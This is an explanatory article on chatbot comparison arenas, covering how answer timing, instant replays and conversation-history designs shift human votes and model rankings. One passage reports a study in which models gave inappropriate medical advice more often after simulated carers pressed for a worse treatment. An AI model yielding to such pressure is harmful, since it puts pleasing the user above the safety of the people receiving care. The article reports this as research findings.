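Even when a site hides the models' names and randomises the sides, raters can see that one answer finishes before the other. They may find the quick answer impressive or think the slow one is more thoughtful. Either preference consistently favours the same models, so sites have to control how the answers appear on screen or adjust the votes afterwards.

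Some studies of speed and preference found that slower answers do better, one found that they do worse, and one found no clear effect. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies looked at different parts of the wait.

### Three parts of the wait

A rater first waits for an answer to begin, while the model reads the message and perhaps reasons about it. The text then appears at some pace, and eventually the last word arrives. The three quantities are related:

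time to the last word = delay before the first word + length / pace

Length is usually counted in tokens, the pieces of text that models generate one at a time. A token averages about three quarters of an English word.

Suppose A starts after 1 second and writes 100 tokens a second, while B reasons for 12 seconds and then writes 50 tokens a second. Both answers are 500 tokens long. The table shows when a rater would see each answer under four display policies.

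| Display policy | First word (A, B) | Last word (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Show each answer as the model writes it | 1 s, 12 s | 6 s, 22 s |
| Start both together | 12 s, 12 s | 12–17 s, 22 s |
| Hold both until both are complete | 22 s, 22 s | 22 s, 22 s |
| Start both together at 40 tokens a second | 12 s, 12 s | 24.5 s, 24.5 s |

Scale AI's text ranking uses the first policy. According to Scale AI, both answers stream at the same time and in real time, so the rater sees any difference in speed. The company records how long each answer took to load and adjusts for the difference in its statistical model. This keeps comparisons close to ordinary chatbot use, but the ranking depends on the adjustment being right.

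Scale AI's Voice Showdown starts both answers together by waiting until both models have produced their first token, as Gosai and colleagues explain. In the launch announcement, they say that this prevents speed from biasing preference. That claim is too strong for written answers, because the method matches only when the first words appear. In the example, A still finishes at least 5 seconds before B.

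The claim is more reasonable for spoken answers, since people hear them at the pace of speech however fast the model produced them. But people can't listen to two answers at once, and the site always plays Response A first. Gosai and colleagues estimate that being played first adds 0.05 to an answer's log-odds of winning, or a little over one percentage point between equal models, and their ranking corrects for this.

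Starting both answers together causes a less obvious problem when one model is much slower to begin. A finishes its answer by the sixth second, but the site can't show any of it until the twelfth. If the software then releases all the saved text at once, A's answer appears in a single block beside one that is still streaming. To avoid this, the software has to release the text gradually, which is why the table gives a range of times for A's last word.

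The French government's arena also appears to start both answers together, although accounts of it differ. The site's designers write in *compar:IA* that the answers are displayed simultaneously once generated, which could mean that visitors see nothing until both are complete. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, read the site's source code and concluded that both answers appear once both models have begun, and that each then grows as its text arrives. Their account is more specific, and the recorded timings discussed below would be hard to interpret without it.

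Showing the two answers only when both are complete removes any difference in timing between them. Copilot Arena does this with its code completions. The method suits completions because they are short, but Chi and colleagues found that the longer the slower completion took, the less likely users were to accept either one, which reduces the number of votes. The researchers responded by choosing fast pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

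In a chat arena the wait would be far longer. The median visitor in a large sample from the French site waited 26 seconds for the slower of two answers, and under this policy would have had nothing to read during that time. But holding answers back is unavoidable when one of the systems can't stream. A system that writes several answers and shows only the one it scores highest has to finish them all first, so a fair comparison has to hold back the other system's answer too.

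If two answers start at the same time and appear at the same speed, only a difference in length can make one finish before the other. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, built software that controls both the start and the speed for a single chatbot. It stores the model's output, waits for a set time and then releases 25 tokens a second. An arena could do the same for two answers, as long as the shared speed is no faster than the slower model can write. Few readers would feel held back at 25 tokens a second, which is roughly 19 words a second and several times faster than most people read.

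### When an answer appears all at once

The best evidence that display affects votes comes from a programming fault on the French site. In March 2026 the site began storing first answers to save money. When a visitor opened with a message that a model had already answered in the past two days or so, the software chose at random whether to show a stored answer or have that model write a new one while the visitor watched.

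The developers meant these replays to look like ordinary streaming. The code cut a longer stored answer into about fifteen pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each, so the replay should have taken about 3 seconds. But the server ended the pause early whenever the other model produced text. The median replay took only 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median fresh answer to the same set of messages. A quarter of the fresh answers took more than 20 seconds.

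Chen and colleagues used this accident to estimate what instant display does to a vote. In simplified form, their model is

chance that the left answer wins = baseline + β × (L − R)

L is 1 if the left answer is a replay and 0 otherwise, and R is defined the same way for the right answer. The baseline depends on the message, the pair of models, the week and which of the answers could have been replays. This matters because short, common questions produced more replays than others, so simply comparing replays with all other answers would have confused the effect of the display with the effect of the question.

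Across 1,005 decisive votes (votes that picked one answer), β was −25.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −34 to −17. Replays won only 22% of the 474 decisive votes between a replay and a fresh answer. When both answers were fresh, or both were replays, the left one won about half the time, as expected.

Leaving out ties makes the effect look larger than it would in a ranking that counts them. With each tie counted as half a win, being a replay lowered an answer's win rate by 15.9 percentage points. Between equal models, that is still equivalent to a gap of about 110 Elo points, far more than the position effects found in chat comparisons. Ties were less common when exactly one answer was a replay, so raters evidently noticed a difference and preferred the other answer.

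The wording of the answers can't explain this. Chen and colleagues found 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both as fresh answers and as replays. On average, each text won 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it was replayed. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because the fresh showing always came first and the opponents could differ. But adjusting for the opposing model and the length of its answer hardly changed the result.

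Voters on the site can attach labels to their choice, and none of these concerned speed. Compared with fresh answers, replays were 21 percentage points less likely to be called complete, 13 points more likely to be called superficial and 8 points more likely to be called incorrect. The differences were about the same when the texts were identical, so, as in the experiment with identical stockings, people gave reasons that could not have been the real ones. The labels are optional and submitted with the vote, so some voters may have chosen an answer first and then justified it. Either way, a site can't find out whether speed matters by reading raters' explanations.

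Several other explanations for the loss fail. Outdated replays do not explain it, since it was still 24.7 points without messages that depended on the time or current events. Replays also did not change how often a conversation ended in a vote, so the loss is unlikely to have come from a different set of people voting. For the same model and message, visitors who got replays had about as much experience with the site as those who got fresh answers.

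A replay might also lose only because the answer beside it was still appearing and looked more carefully made. Visitors can give a single answer a thumbs-up, and these ratings suggest that the contrast is part of the explanation. Fresh answers shown beside other fresh answers got a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay. So people seem to like instant answers less even without the contrast, but the contrast roughly doubles the penalty. This is reassuring for sites that hold both answers until both are complete, because people may like both a little less but neither model gains an advantage.

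People might mark down an instant answer for either of two reasons. They may value work they can see, an effect researchers call the labor illusion. In earlier experiments with travel and dating websites, people valued the same results more after watching the site search for them. Or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually, and be more likely to skim a block of text. Chen and colleagues propose telling half of a group of readers that software sets the pace at which the text appears. The penalty for instant answers should shrink among those readers if visible effort is the cause, and stay the same if ease of reading is.

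The result may not fully apply to other arenas. A replay changed the pace, the time to the last word and the reader's chance to follow along, all at once. The ten most common messages accounted for 62% of the answers that could have been replays, and many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. However, longer answers received most of the votes, and the estimated loss was larger for them, at 48 points for pairs averaging more than 1,500 characters compared with 19 for those under 300. The estimate for short answers is very imprecise, so this trend is uncertain.

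Few live models write a long answer in a third of a second, so the experiment applies more directly to stored answers and to sites that release a finished answer in one block while the other model is still writing. It doesn't show that a model loses votes by being twice as fast as its rival.

The replay penalty probably had little effect on the French site's overall ranking. Replays made up roughly 7% of first answers in the two months studied, and they could affect any model. If one model had replays in an extra 10% of its comparisons, it would lose about 1.6 points of its score, or 11 Elo points. Popular models would be the most exposed, because a replay can occur only when the model has recently answered the same message. In October 2026 the developers changed the code so that each answer streams at its own pace. The data end in May, so they can't show whether this change removed the penalty.

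### When a streamed answer takes longer

Nearly all chatbot answers stream, so most arena operators have more reason to worry about slow streams than about instant answers. In a second study, Chen and colleagues examined 324,029 conversations on the French site in which both first answers were fresh. The median answer took 20 seconds to complete.

The researchers defined an answer's slowness as the extra time it took compared with what the same model usually needed that month for the same amount of text and reasoning. Comparing raw times would have mixed up speed with length, because long answers take longer and tend to win. The extra time could still depend on the question, so they also made an estimate based only on congestion. When a company's servers are busy, its model is slow for everyone that day, whatever they ask. The slowness of a model's answers to other visitors on the same day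 therefore predicts a delay that has little to do with a visitor's own question.

Neither method found a clear effect on the 80,205 decisive votes. When an answer took twice as long as usual, its chance of winning rose by about 0.1 percentage points in the simple comparison and fell by 2.0 points in the one based on congestion. The 95% interval for the second estimate runs from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4.

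Chen and colleagues emphasise that this rules out a large gain from being slow. It doesn't rule out a loss of 5.4 points, which would matter because it equals about 37 Elo points. The simple comparison is much more precise, with a margin of about half a point either way, but more vulnerable to differences between questions.

Some of their other results suggest a small penalty for slower answers, which got slightly fewer thumbs-up and slightly more thumbs-down. A version of the congestion analysis that ignored which model was on the left also showed a loss of 4.6 points for a doubling of the time, which was barely statistically significant. The main version is preferable because it accounts for the difference in strength between the left and right models, but the result's sensitivity to this choice is a reason for caution.

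In *compar:IA*, the site's designers suggest that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable, and that slow ones may lose votes whatever their content. Chen and colleagues found the opposite for instant answers. Among answers that stream, faster ones may still have an advantage, even if a small one. The clearest drawback of a slow exchange was that visitors were less likely to ask another question.

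### Slower answers that people rated higher

Scale AI, by contrast, found that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. This result comes from the statistical model behind its text ranking, which also accounts for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may subconsciously take a long wait as a sign that the chatbot is thinking more deeply, but adds that a factor missing from the statistical model could be responsible.

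Tan and colleagues tested the idea of a thoughtful pause directly. They asked 240 people in the United States to do three short writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, and randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every answer. After the delay, the text appeared at 25 tokens a second for everyone.

On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 on average after 2-second delays, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, and the rating after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either. The delay had no significant effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding or trust, or on whether the answers met expectations. People sent about the same number of messages whatever the delay.

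Tan and colleagues asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45% described little or no effect. Another 31% took the pause as a sign that the chatbot was thinking or processing, which supports the idea that some people read a pause as effort. A further 14% wondered whether something was wrong with the system, most often after long waits.

The effect on thoughtfulness is believable but modest, at about a third of a point. The evidence on usefulness is weaker, because at least one of seven ratings is fairly likely to differ by chance, and the usefulness result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for that. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. That cutoff allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so the exclusions may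 have made the groups less comparable.

A greater difficulty is that each participant in this experiment experienced only one delay and never compared two answers. In an arena, someone who sees one answer start 18 seconds before the other may be impressed by the faster one, or may finish reading it before the other begins. An experiment on votes would have to vary the delay of one answer while keeping the other's delay fixed.

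The result probably doesn't extend to speech either, because a pause of several seconds that is normal while a chatbot drafts a letter is awkward in a conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested three delays in spoken conversations with virtual characters and found that longer delays made the characters seem less competent and less engaging. When asked for a favourite, 31 of 54 participants chose a character that replied after 1.5 seconds.

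### Why these results can all be true

The findings are easier to reconcile because each case changed something different. With replays, people no longer watched the answer appear. Congestion made answers take longer to finish, but people still watched them appear. Tan and colleagues changed only the delay before the first word. People could dislike instant text, be mostly indifferent to a slower stream, and still judge an answer somewhat more favorably after a pause at the start.

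Scale AI's finding is different because nobody assigned the waiting times. Slow models are often strong, since many reason at length before answering. A simple comparison would attribute the benefits of that reasoning to the wait. Scale AI's statistical model partly deals with this by giving each chatbot its own strength, but a single strength can't capture an advantage that a chatbot has only on some questions.

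Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, and found that thinking helped on difficult questions but made little difference on easy ones. This could produce the link with loading time. Suppose, for example, that raters don't care about speed, and that the thinking version takes 2 seconds longer and wins half the time on easy questions, but takes 20 seconds longer and wins 60% of the time on hard ones. Longer waits would then go with more wins. Adjusting for the model's average strength wouldn't remove this pattern, because the wait and the benefit both increase with the difficulty of the question.

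The congestion study largely avoids this problem. It compares answers with similar amounts of reasoning, and its second estimate uses only delays that also affected other visitors. It is therefore better evidence of whether waiting itself wins votes than Scale AI's association is. The two sites also have different users and displays, so a real difference between them remains possible.

None of these studies measured the effect of a typical speed difference between two live models, where one starts sooner, writes faster and finishes earlier. The congestion study comes closest, but it combines the delay before the first word with the time spent writing. An arena could separate the two effects by randomly delaying the start of some answers and slowing the pace of others.

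### Whether a ranking should count speed at all

People who build rankings disagree about whether speed is a bias or part of what users are voting on. If a ranking is meant to compare the text that models write, speed is a bias, because the same text should not win 57% of votes under one display and 29% under another. Chi and colleagues equalise timing for this reason, and Voice Showdown equalises when the answers start.

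A ranking meant to compare the service people receive should take speed into account. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions would reasonably prefer one that answers in 3 seconds to one that takes a minute to produce much the same text. Speed matters even more for code completion, because a suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed the line. Copilot Arena holds back the faster model's suggestion until the slower one is ready, which hides a difference that matters to its users.

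The choice can change a model's rank by several places. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from joint second to joint seventh.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right treatment depends on what the ranking is for. They also point out a problem with using votes to measure service, which is that a delay affecting both answers makes the user wait but doesn't change which answer wins. Their own results add a second problem, which is that users can favour the slower answer. The instant answers on the French site lost even though they offered the same words with less waiting, which is better service by any ordinary standard.

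A model may also run at a different speed on an arena than it does for customers elsewhere. The French site reaches many of its models through outside hosting companies, and a model with downloadable weights can run at very different speeds on different hosts. Until October 2026, a fault in the site's own server also let one slow model delay every other visitor's request. If speed affects votes on such a site, the votes partly depend on the site's choice of host and the quality of its software.

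Letting speed influence votes could give companies a reason to slow their models down. Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow their answers. They acknowledge that this can mislead people into thinking the system is reasoning, and recommend telling users about the delay or letting them control it. Chen and colleagues advise against adding delay to make answers seem thoughtful, since they found no detectable benefit from longer waits. Showing both answers on the same schedule would remove the incentive to add delay for the sake of rankings.

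For a general chat ranking, it is probably better to show both answers with the same timing during the vote and publish each model's typical delay and pace beside its score. A timer can measure speed, and readers can then decide how much a ten-second wait matters. This approach is harder to apply to code completion, because a late answer may have no value. A ranking of completions should probably also report how often users accept each model's suggestions at its normal speed.

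## What each model reads when the dialogue continues

A site that allows follow-up messages has to decide what each model reads before it answers again. A chatbot doesn't remember a dialogue by itself, so the software sends it the earlier messages and answers with each new message. The software can include answers that another model wrote, and these normally look like the model's own earlier replies.

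With separate histories, each model reads only its own earlier answers. With a shared history, both models read the same earlier dialogue before they answer the next message.

Suppose a user asks for a dinner to cook for six friends, then mentions that one of them is vegetarian, then asks for a shopping list. Model A suggests a lentil curry and model B suggests roast chicken. The second message is easy for a model whose history contains the curry, but a model whose history contains the chicken has to rework the meal.

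### Separate histories and one final vote

In the original Chatbot Arena, each model read the user's messages and its own earlier replies, but not the other model's. At the second turn, A replies that its curry already suits everyone, while B adds a mushroom pie for the vegetarian. At the third, each writes a shopping list for its own menu. The user then casts one vote on the two complete dialogues. The user may vote for A because its list was clearer, because they prefer curry, or because A never needed correcting.

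The user could also vote earlier, but voting ended the conversation (Lambert, *ChatBotArena*, 2024), so no earlier vote could influence what the models read.

The two dialogues share only the user's messages, and each message has to make sense in both. If only B has suggested cooking a whole chicken and the user asks whether thighs would work instead, A can't answer sensibly. Users can avoid this by keeping their follow-ups general, but then they test the models on vaguer requests than they would normally make. They may also follow the more promising dialogue and neglect the other.

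These problems affected few votes in practice, because most were based on a single exchange. For the same reason, the ranking contained little evidence about long conversations, and Lambert suggested changing the interface to encourage them.

When a single vote covers several turns, the last ones may count for more. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, asked paid workers to chat with one of four small chatbots for six turns. The workers marked whether each answer was engaging, human-like or interesting, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers estimated how much each turn's marks contributed to the final rating. Later turns generally contributed more, which the researchers describe as a possible recency bias.

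The workers' first message was always "Hi!", so the opening answers were mostly greetings and gave people little to judge, which could explain at least part of this. The study also had only about 68 conversations per chatbot, and each worker rated one chatbot at a time, so it didn't test head-to-head votes. But psychologists have found that recency matters more when people judge immediately, as visitors to an arena do. If the effect carries over to head-to-head votes, the shopping list counts for more than the choice of meal, and a model that starts badly and recovers has an advantage over one that starts well and gets worse.

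### Continuing from the chosen answer

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used a shared history to train and compare versions of Anthropic's chatbot. At every turn, paid workers saw two answers and chose one to continue with. Smith and colleagues used the same method in another part of their study, comparing the same two models over six turns.

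If the user picks the roast chicken, A and B both read that suggestion before the second message, and both have to find something for the vegetarian. The second vote then measures which of them does this better. If the mushroom pie wins, both write a shopping list for chicken and pie, and the user can easily compare the two lists. The user casts three votes over the dialogue, each on answers to the same request in the same context.

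But A never suggested roast chicken, so its second answer has to correct B's menu. The method also hides some of the damage a bad answer would do in normal use. A model that makes a mistake loses one vote and then continues from its rival's better answer, whereas its user would normally have been left with the mistake.

The instructions for choosing an answer also affect what the models read later. In a separate task, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two answers at each turn. Those dialogues tended to get worse as they went on, while ordinary ones tended to improve. The researchers believe this difference made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They recommend that others mainly let users choose the answer that moves the conversation in the better direction.

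### Drawing new models after each vote

In the interface that Arena, then called LMArena, launched on 27 May 2025, the models change after each vote. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, both new models receive the winning answer. If the roast chicken answer wins, models C and D both receive it before they answer the message about the vegetarian. The second vote compares how well two new models continue the same dialogue, which usually neither of them started.

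This avoids a problem with keeping the same two models, which is that only one of them wrote the last answer. However, the first vote still decides whether C and D get the easy or the hard version of the second message.

LMArena uses the term "evaluation order" for a vote's position among the votes in one continuous dialogue. About 70% of the votes in its data were the first in their dialogue, and one dialogue contained 118 votes. Each of these votes counts towards the ranking.

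Users can still send several messages before they vote, and about 18% of first votes came after more than one turn. The same two models answer until the vote, and the published data contain a separate conversation for each side, so the histories evidently stay separate. The interface therefore combines the two approaches, with separate histories before a vote and usually a shared one after it.

Arena's current guide, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, doesn't specify which answer the new models receive after a vote. Arena warns in its FAQ that earlier context "may not carry over" when users switch between matchups. The 2025 history rule may therefore have changed, or it may not apply to every chat.

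### Bringing a challenger into an existing chat

A comparison can also begin in the middle of an ordinary chat, as in Scale AI's Showdown. Suppose the user has been talking to B, which has suggested roast chicken. When the user mentions the vegetarian, the software brings in A as a challenger, and both models read the same dialogue and answer that message.

Both models read the same text, but B wrote the earlier answer in it. The vote therefore measures whether A can take over B's conversation better than B can continue it. That is useful to someone thinking of switching models halfway through a task. It is less useful to someone deciding which model to start with, because A never had the chance to give its own first answer.

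Under the rules that Scale AI published in September 2025, the user's choice of model influences the dialogue before the first comparison, but no vote does. After the vote, the winning answer stays in the dialogue even if the user keeps the original model, so one model may have to write the shopping list for a meal that another planned.

Arena has tested a similar arrangement since March 2026. It turns 10% of chats with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, both of which read the earlier dialogue. The user returns to the ordinary chat after voting, according to Arena's help pages. A third model usually wrote the earlier answers, so neither competitor has the advantage of continuing its own work.

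The votes have counted towards the ranking since May. Arena reports that these comparisons include more long messages, difficult requests and coding than its usual ones. They therefore change the mix of tasks in the ranking as well as the history that the models read.

### Choosing a favourite first

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, compared different models only at the first turn. (PRISM preceded PRISM-X, the experiment with four panels.) Participants sent their opening message to up to four models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software kept the highest-rated model and dropped the others. From the second turn on, participants rated two answers from that one model, which differed because chatbots choose their words partly at random.

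If the curry gets the highest rating, A writes two replies to the message about the vegetarian. Because A wrote both, the participant's preference between them can't help to rank A against B, though it can help developers learn which kinds of answer people like. The ratings of the two replies at these later turns were closer together than the ratings of different models' replies at the first turn.

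In PRISM's opening comparison, all four models read only the user's first message, so no earlier result can influence their answers. The result determines which model the participant talks to for the rest of the conversation. PRISM's 8,011 conversations average 3.4 turns, so a ranking that avoids the influence of earlier results can use only a minority of the turns.

### What happens after a tie

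When models share a history, the dialogue can continue from only one answer, so a design that allows ties needs a rule for handling them. Bai and colleagues avoided ties by discarding comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference. PRISM chose at random between models with the same top rating.

After a tie in LMArena's 2025 interface, each of the next two models receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen, so their histories differ. If the user declares the curry and the chicken equally good, C may receive the curry and D the chicken, which gives C the easier task. As long as the site assigns sides at random, this doesn't consistently favour any model, but it makes the second vote less informative. The same rule applies when the user rejects both answers, so the new models have to build on suggestions that the user disliked.

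Showdown keeps the current model's answer after a tie, which disrupts the user's conversation as little as possible. The challenger's answer therefore enters the dialogue only if it wins outright, so a current model that often ties will mostly have its own earlier answers as context.

Two versions of Liu and colleagues' task let workers select both answers or neither. When workers selected both, the software picked one at random to continue the dialogue. When they selected neither, the software again picked one at random in one version, and in the other it asked the worker to write a better reply.

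A random pick favours neither author and makes the history depend less on who won the last comparison. In the version that always picked at random, this happened in 14% to 20% of turns when two models competed. But after a worker rejects both answers, a random pick means the dialogue always continues from a bad one.

A reply from the worker avoids this and treats the models equally, since neither of them wrote it. Liu and colleagues checked 33 such replies and judged 73% of them at least as good as the chatbots' answers. However, some workers accepted poor answers to avoid writing their own, which can give a model credit it doesn't deserve.

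Liu and colleagues warn that forced choices can exaggerate a difference between similar models. Across three pairs of models, the stronger model led by 22 to 24 percentage points in the third version of the task, where workers had to pick one answer, and by 6 to 12 points in the other two versions. Chance may explain part of the larger lead, since each forced comparison had only about 200 turns.

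The table sets out what the models read under each design.

| Design | Same for both models | Different between the models | Does the history depend on an earlier result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate histories and one final vote | The user's messages | Each reads its own earlier answers | No |
| Same two models, continuing from the chosen answer | The whole earlier dialogue | Which earlier answers each model wrote | Yes, from the second turn |
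| New models after each vote | After a win, the winning answer; after a tie, only the user's messages | After a win, nothing in the text; after a tie, the previous answer | Yes, from the second vote |
| Challenger to the user's current model | The whole earlier dialogue | The current model usually wrote the earlier answers | Not at the first comparison, but yes afterwards |
| Four models, then two answers from the favourite | The opening message, and later the model as well | At first the model; later only the random choice of words | Yes, from the second turn, and so does the choice of model |
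| Random or user-written answer when no single answer wins | The whole earlier dialogue | Which earlier answers each model wrote | Partly, because chance or the user sometimes decides |

### Testing conversations or comparing answers

The main choice is whether each model continues its own conversation or both continue the same one. Separate histories test whole conversations and are closer to ordinary use, in which a person talks to one chatbot and has to deal with its earlier mistakes. But the two conversations can diverge so much that the rater is comparing answers to different requests. A shared history keeps the request the same, but at least one model then has to continue a conversation it didn't write. Some models seem to do worse when the earlier answers came from another company's model.

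An invented example shows how far the two approaches can differ. Suppose A makes a serious mistake in 10% of its answers and B in 20%, and a mistake spoils every later answer that builds on it. Raters choose the sound answer over the spoiled one, and split evenly if both are sound or both are spoiled. With separate histories, A's dialogue is still sound after three turns with probability 0.9³ = 73%, and B's with probability 0.8³ = 51%. A's share of the final votes is

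0.73 × 0.49 + ½ × (0.73 × 0.51 + 0.27 × 0.49) = 61%

With a shared history, both models continue from a sound answer unless both have just made a mistake, which happens only 2% of the time. A's share of the votes at each turn is therefore close to its share at the first:

0.9 × 0.2 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 55%

A leads by 77 Elo points in the first case and about 35 in the second. Both figures are correct. The 77-point lead measures the experience of a user who stays with one model for three turns, while the 35-point lead measures the quality of single answers.

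But judgements of whole conversations don't always show the larger difference. Smith and colleagues compared their shared-history method with one in which raters read two finished conversations, each between a person and one chatbot, and chose the chatbot they would prefer to talk to. In one pair, the chatbots differed only in that one had been trained further on dialogue. That chatbot won most of the turns in 93% of the shared dialogues, but raters of finished conversations preferred it only 70% of the time. In a pair that differed in size, the larger chatbot won most of the turns in 49% of the shared dialogues, and raters of finished conversations preferred it 56% of the time.

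Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice a nonsensical reply more easily when they are in the middle of the conversation, while subtler differences show up only over a whole dialogue. That is plausible, but the comparisons differed in more than conversation history. The people who judged finished conversations hadn't taken part in them, and the 93% combines five votes per dialogue, which makes a consistent advantage look larger. The study also covered only three pairs of small chatbots, all much weaker than current ones.

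A shared history is probably better for finding out which model gives the better next answer, and it yields more votes per dialogue. Separate histories are more suitable for a ranking meant to help people choose a chatbot for long tasks, provided that users continue for several turns before they vote.

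## How an early win can change later comparisons

When a dialogue continues from the winning answer, the user has just decided that one model did better, the next message will probably be about that model's answer, and the models now share the same earlier text. Each of these can shift the second vote, and several of the ways this can happen favour the early loser.

### How an early win can help

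Chatbots tend to repeat what is already in a dialogue. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "context pollution" for errors, invented facts and habits of style that spread from earlier answers into later ones. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of analysing data, and later asked for a different method. The model carried a setting over from the old code, which introduced a bug. Without the earlier answer in its context, it wrote correct code.

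If the same two models stay in the conversation, the winner continues from text that reflects its own style and assumptions. The other model has to adopt these or depart from them, and either can look clumsy. This matters less when the next message doesn't depend on the previous answer. Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of the later messages in real conversations make sense on their own.

An early win can also change what the user asks next. If a model wins a question about household budgets by answering with a spreadsheet, the follow-up questions will probably be about formulas. If the model is good at formulas, its first win has made a second more likely. This matters only if which of the two models does better depends on the conversation so far.

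Earlier turns in a conversation can change which model gives the better next answer. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, using simulated carers who asked for medical advice. They gave every model the same earlier dialogue, in which the carer either asked neutral questions or kept pressing for a worse treatment, and had another AI model judge the next answer. After neutral dialogues about animals, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice 4.4% of the time and Kimi K2.5 8.7%. After dialogues with pressure, the figures were 37.7% and 13.7%. The same reversal occurred in advice about children and older adults. The carer's requests caused the reversal, and no earlier vote was involved. But an early winner whose answers invite such requests would change later comparisons in the same way.

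The rater may also change after an early win, by growing used to the winner's style, learning which side it is on, or wanting to vote consistently. *SWE-Arena* (2025), which describes a site for comparing models on software engineering, mentions first impressions as a possible bias. The site lets users change their vote after seeing more turns. This helps users who discover a mistake late, but the revised vote also reflects the later answers.

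On sites that draw new models after each vote, as Arena does, the early winner rarely appears in the next comparison. If a site picks two of its 50 models at random, the previous winner has a 4% chance of being one of them. Any effect of the early win on the next vote is then mostly on models that resemble the winner, such as others from the same company.

### How an early win can hurt

A good first answer may raise the rater's expectations. Bai and colleagues found smaller gaps between their models than in an earlier study, and they mention raised expectations as one possible reason, since their workers had since been talking mostly to better models. They think the main cause was a change in how the software generated answers.

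Better evidence comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed 1.26 million votes from a public Chatbot Arena log, on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, so people's standards seem to rise over months. But people did not judge more harshly just after seeing a strong model. This part of the study is close to an experiment, because the site chose which models each person saw.

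In that period, each dialogue could supply only one counted vote, so the strong model had appeared in a different dialogue, perhaps days earlier. The effect could be larger within a single conversation, but a rater who applied a higher standard equally to both new answers would mainly cast more "both are bad" votes. The higher standard would hurt the early winner specifically only if the rater expected more from that model, for example because it stayed on the same side.

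A rival can also benefit from the winner's text. If A's curry recipe is excellent and both models read it, B can build on it. A would have written a good recipe anyway, so B may gain more from the shared history than A does. When users continue because they want something changed, a model that repeats itself will disappoint them. Huang and colleagues found that models with the full history sometimes rehashed earlier answers instead of addressing the new message. Replacing those answers with one-sentence summaries made the typical new answer about 25% shorter. If models are more inclined to rehash their own text than a rival's, winning early is a disadvantage.

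### How carry-over adds up

A simple model shows how much these effects could matter when the same two chatbots stay in the dialogue. Ignoring ties, let w(t) be A's win rate in the comparison numbered t. Then

w(t) = 0.5 + d + r × (w(t − 1) − 0.5)

Here d is A's lead in a neutral context, where neither model has just won, and r is the carry-over, which is A's win rate after a win minus its win rate after a loss. If d is 0 and r is 0.4, A wins 70% of the comparisons that follow a win and 30% of those that follow a loss.

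In the table's first case, A is better at opening answers, winning 60% of them, but no better than B after that. In the other two cases, A has the same 5-point lead throughout, and the carry-over either helps or hurts the early winner.

| Comparison | d = 0, r = 0.4 | d = 0.05, r = 0.4 | d = 0.05, r = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Second | 54% | 57% | 53% |
| Third | 51.6% | 57.8% | 53.8% |
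| After many | 50% | 58.3% | 53.6% |

In the first case the early advantage fades quickly, because only 40% of it carries over from each comparison to the next. But a ranking that pools all the votes still shows A with an advantage in follow-ups that it doesn't have.

When A has a lasting lead, positive carry-over magnifies it. A's win rate settles at 0.5 + d/(1 − r), which is 58.3% in the second case, or a lead of 58 Elo points. The lead would be 35 points without carry-over and 25 with negative carry-over. The better model stays ahead whether carry-over is positive or negative, so this kind of carry-over distorts the size of a lead more than its direction. It can still reorder a ranking of many models if r differs from pair to pair.

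Carry-over distorts the pooled win rate less when most dialogues are short. If 70% of all votes are first votes, as in LMArena's 2025 data, the overall win rate in the second case is about 56%, a lead of roughly 40 Elo points. A carry-over of 0.4 is also very large. With r = 0.1, the win rate would settle at 55.6% even in an endless dialogue, which gives a lead about 4 Elo points above the true one.

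The formula assumes that only the latest result matters and that r stays constant. Real carry-over could disappear when the user changes the subject, or it could build up, since the whole text may be in one model's style after five turns.

### Why a run of wins is not enough to prove carry-over

Comparing A's results after wins with its results after losses isn't enough to estimate r, because stable tastes can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all raters like A's style and choose A 80% of the time, while the other half choose it 20% of the time. Even if no vote affects the next, A will win more often after a rater has chosen it than after a rater has rejected it.

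Overall, A wins half of its comparisons. But 80% of the people who have just voted for A are people who like its style, so A wins

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

of the comparisons that follow a win. By the same reasoning, it wins 32% of those that follow a loss. Someone who took the difference for carry-over would conclude that r is 0.36, when it is really zero. A dialogue that stays on one subject has the same effect if one model is better at that subject.

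Stable tastes make votes from the same dialogue less informative than votes from different people, but they don't magnify a lead. Carry-over also makes those votes less informative, and it changes the average as well.

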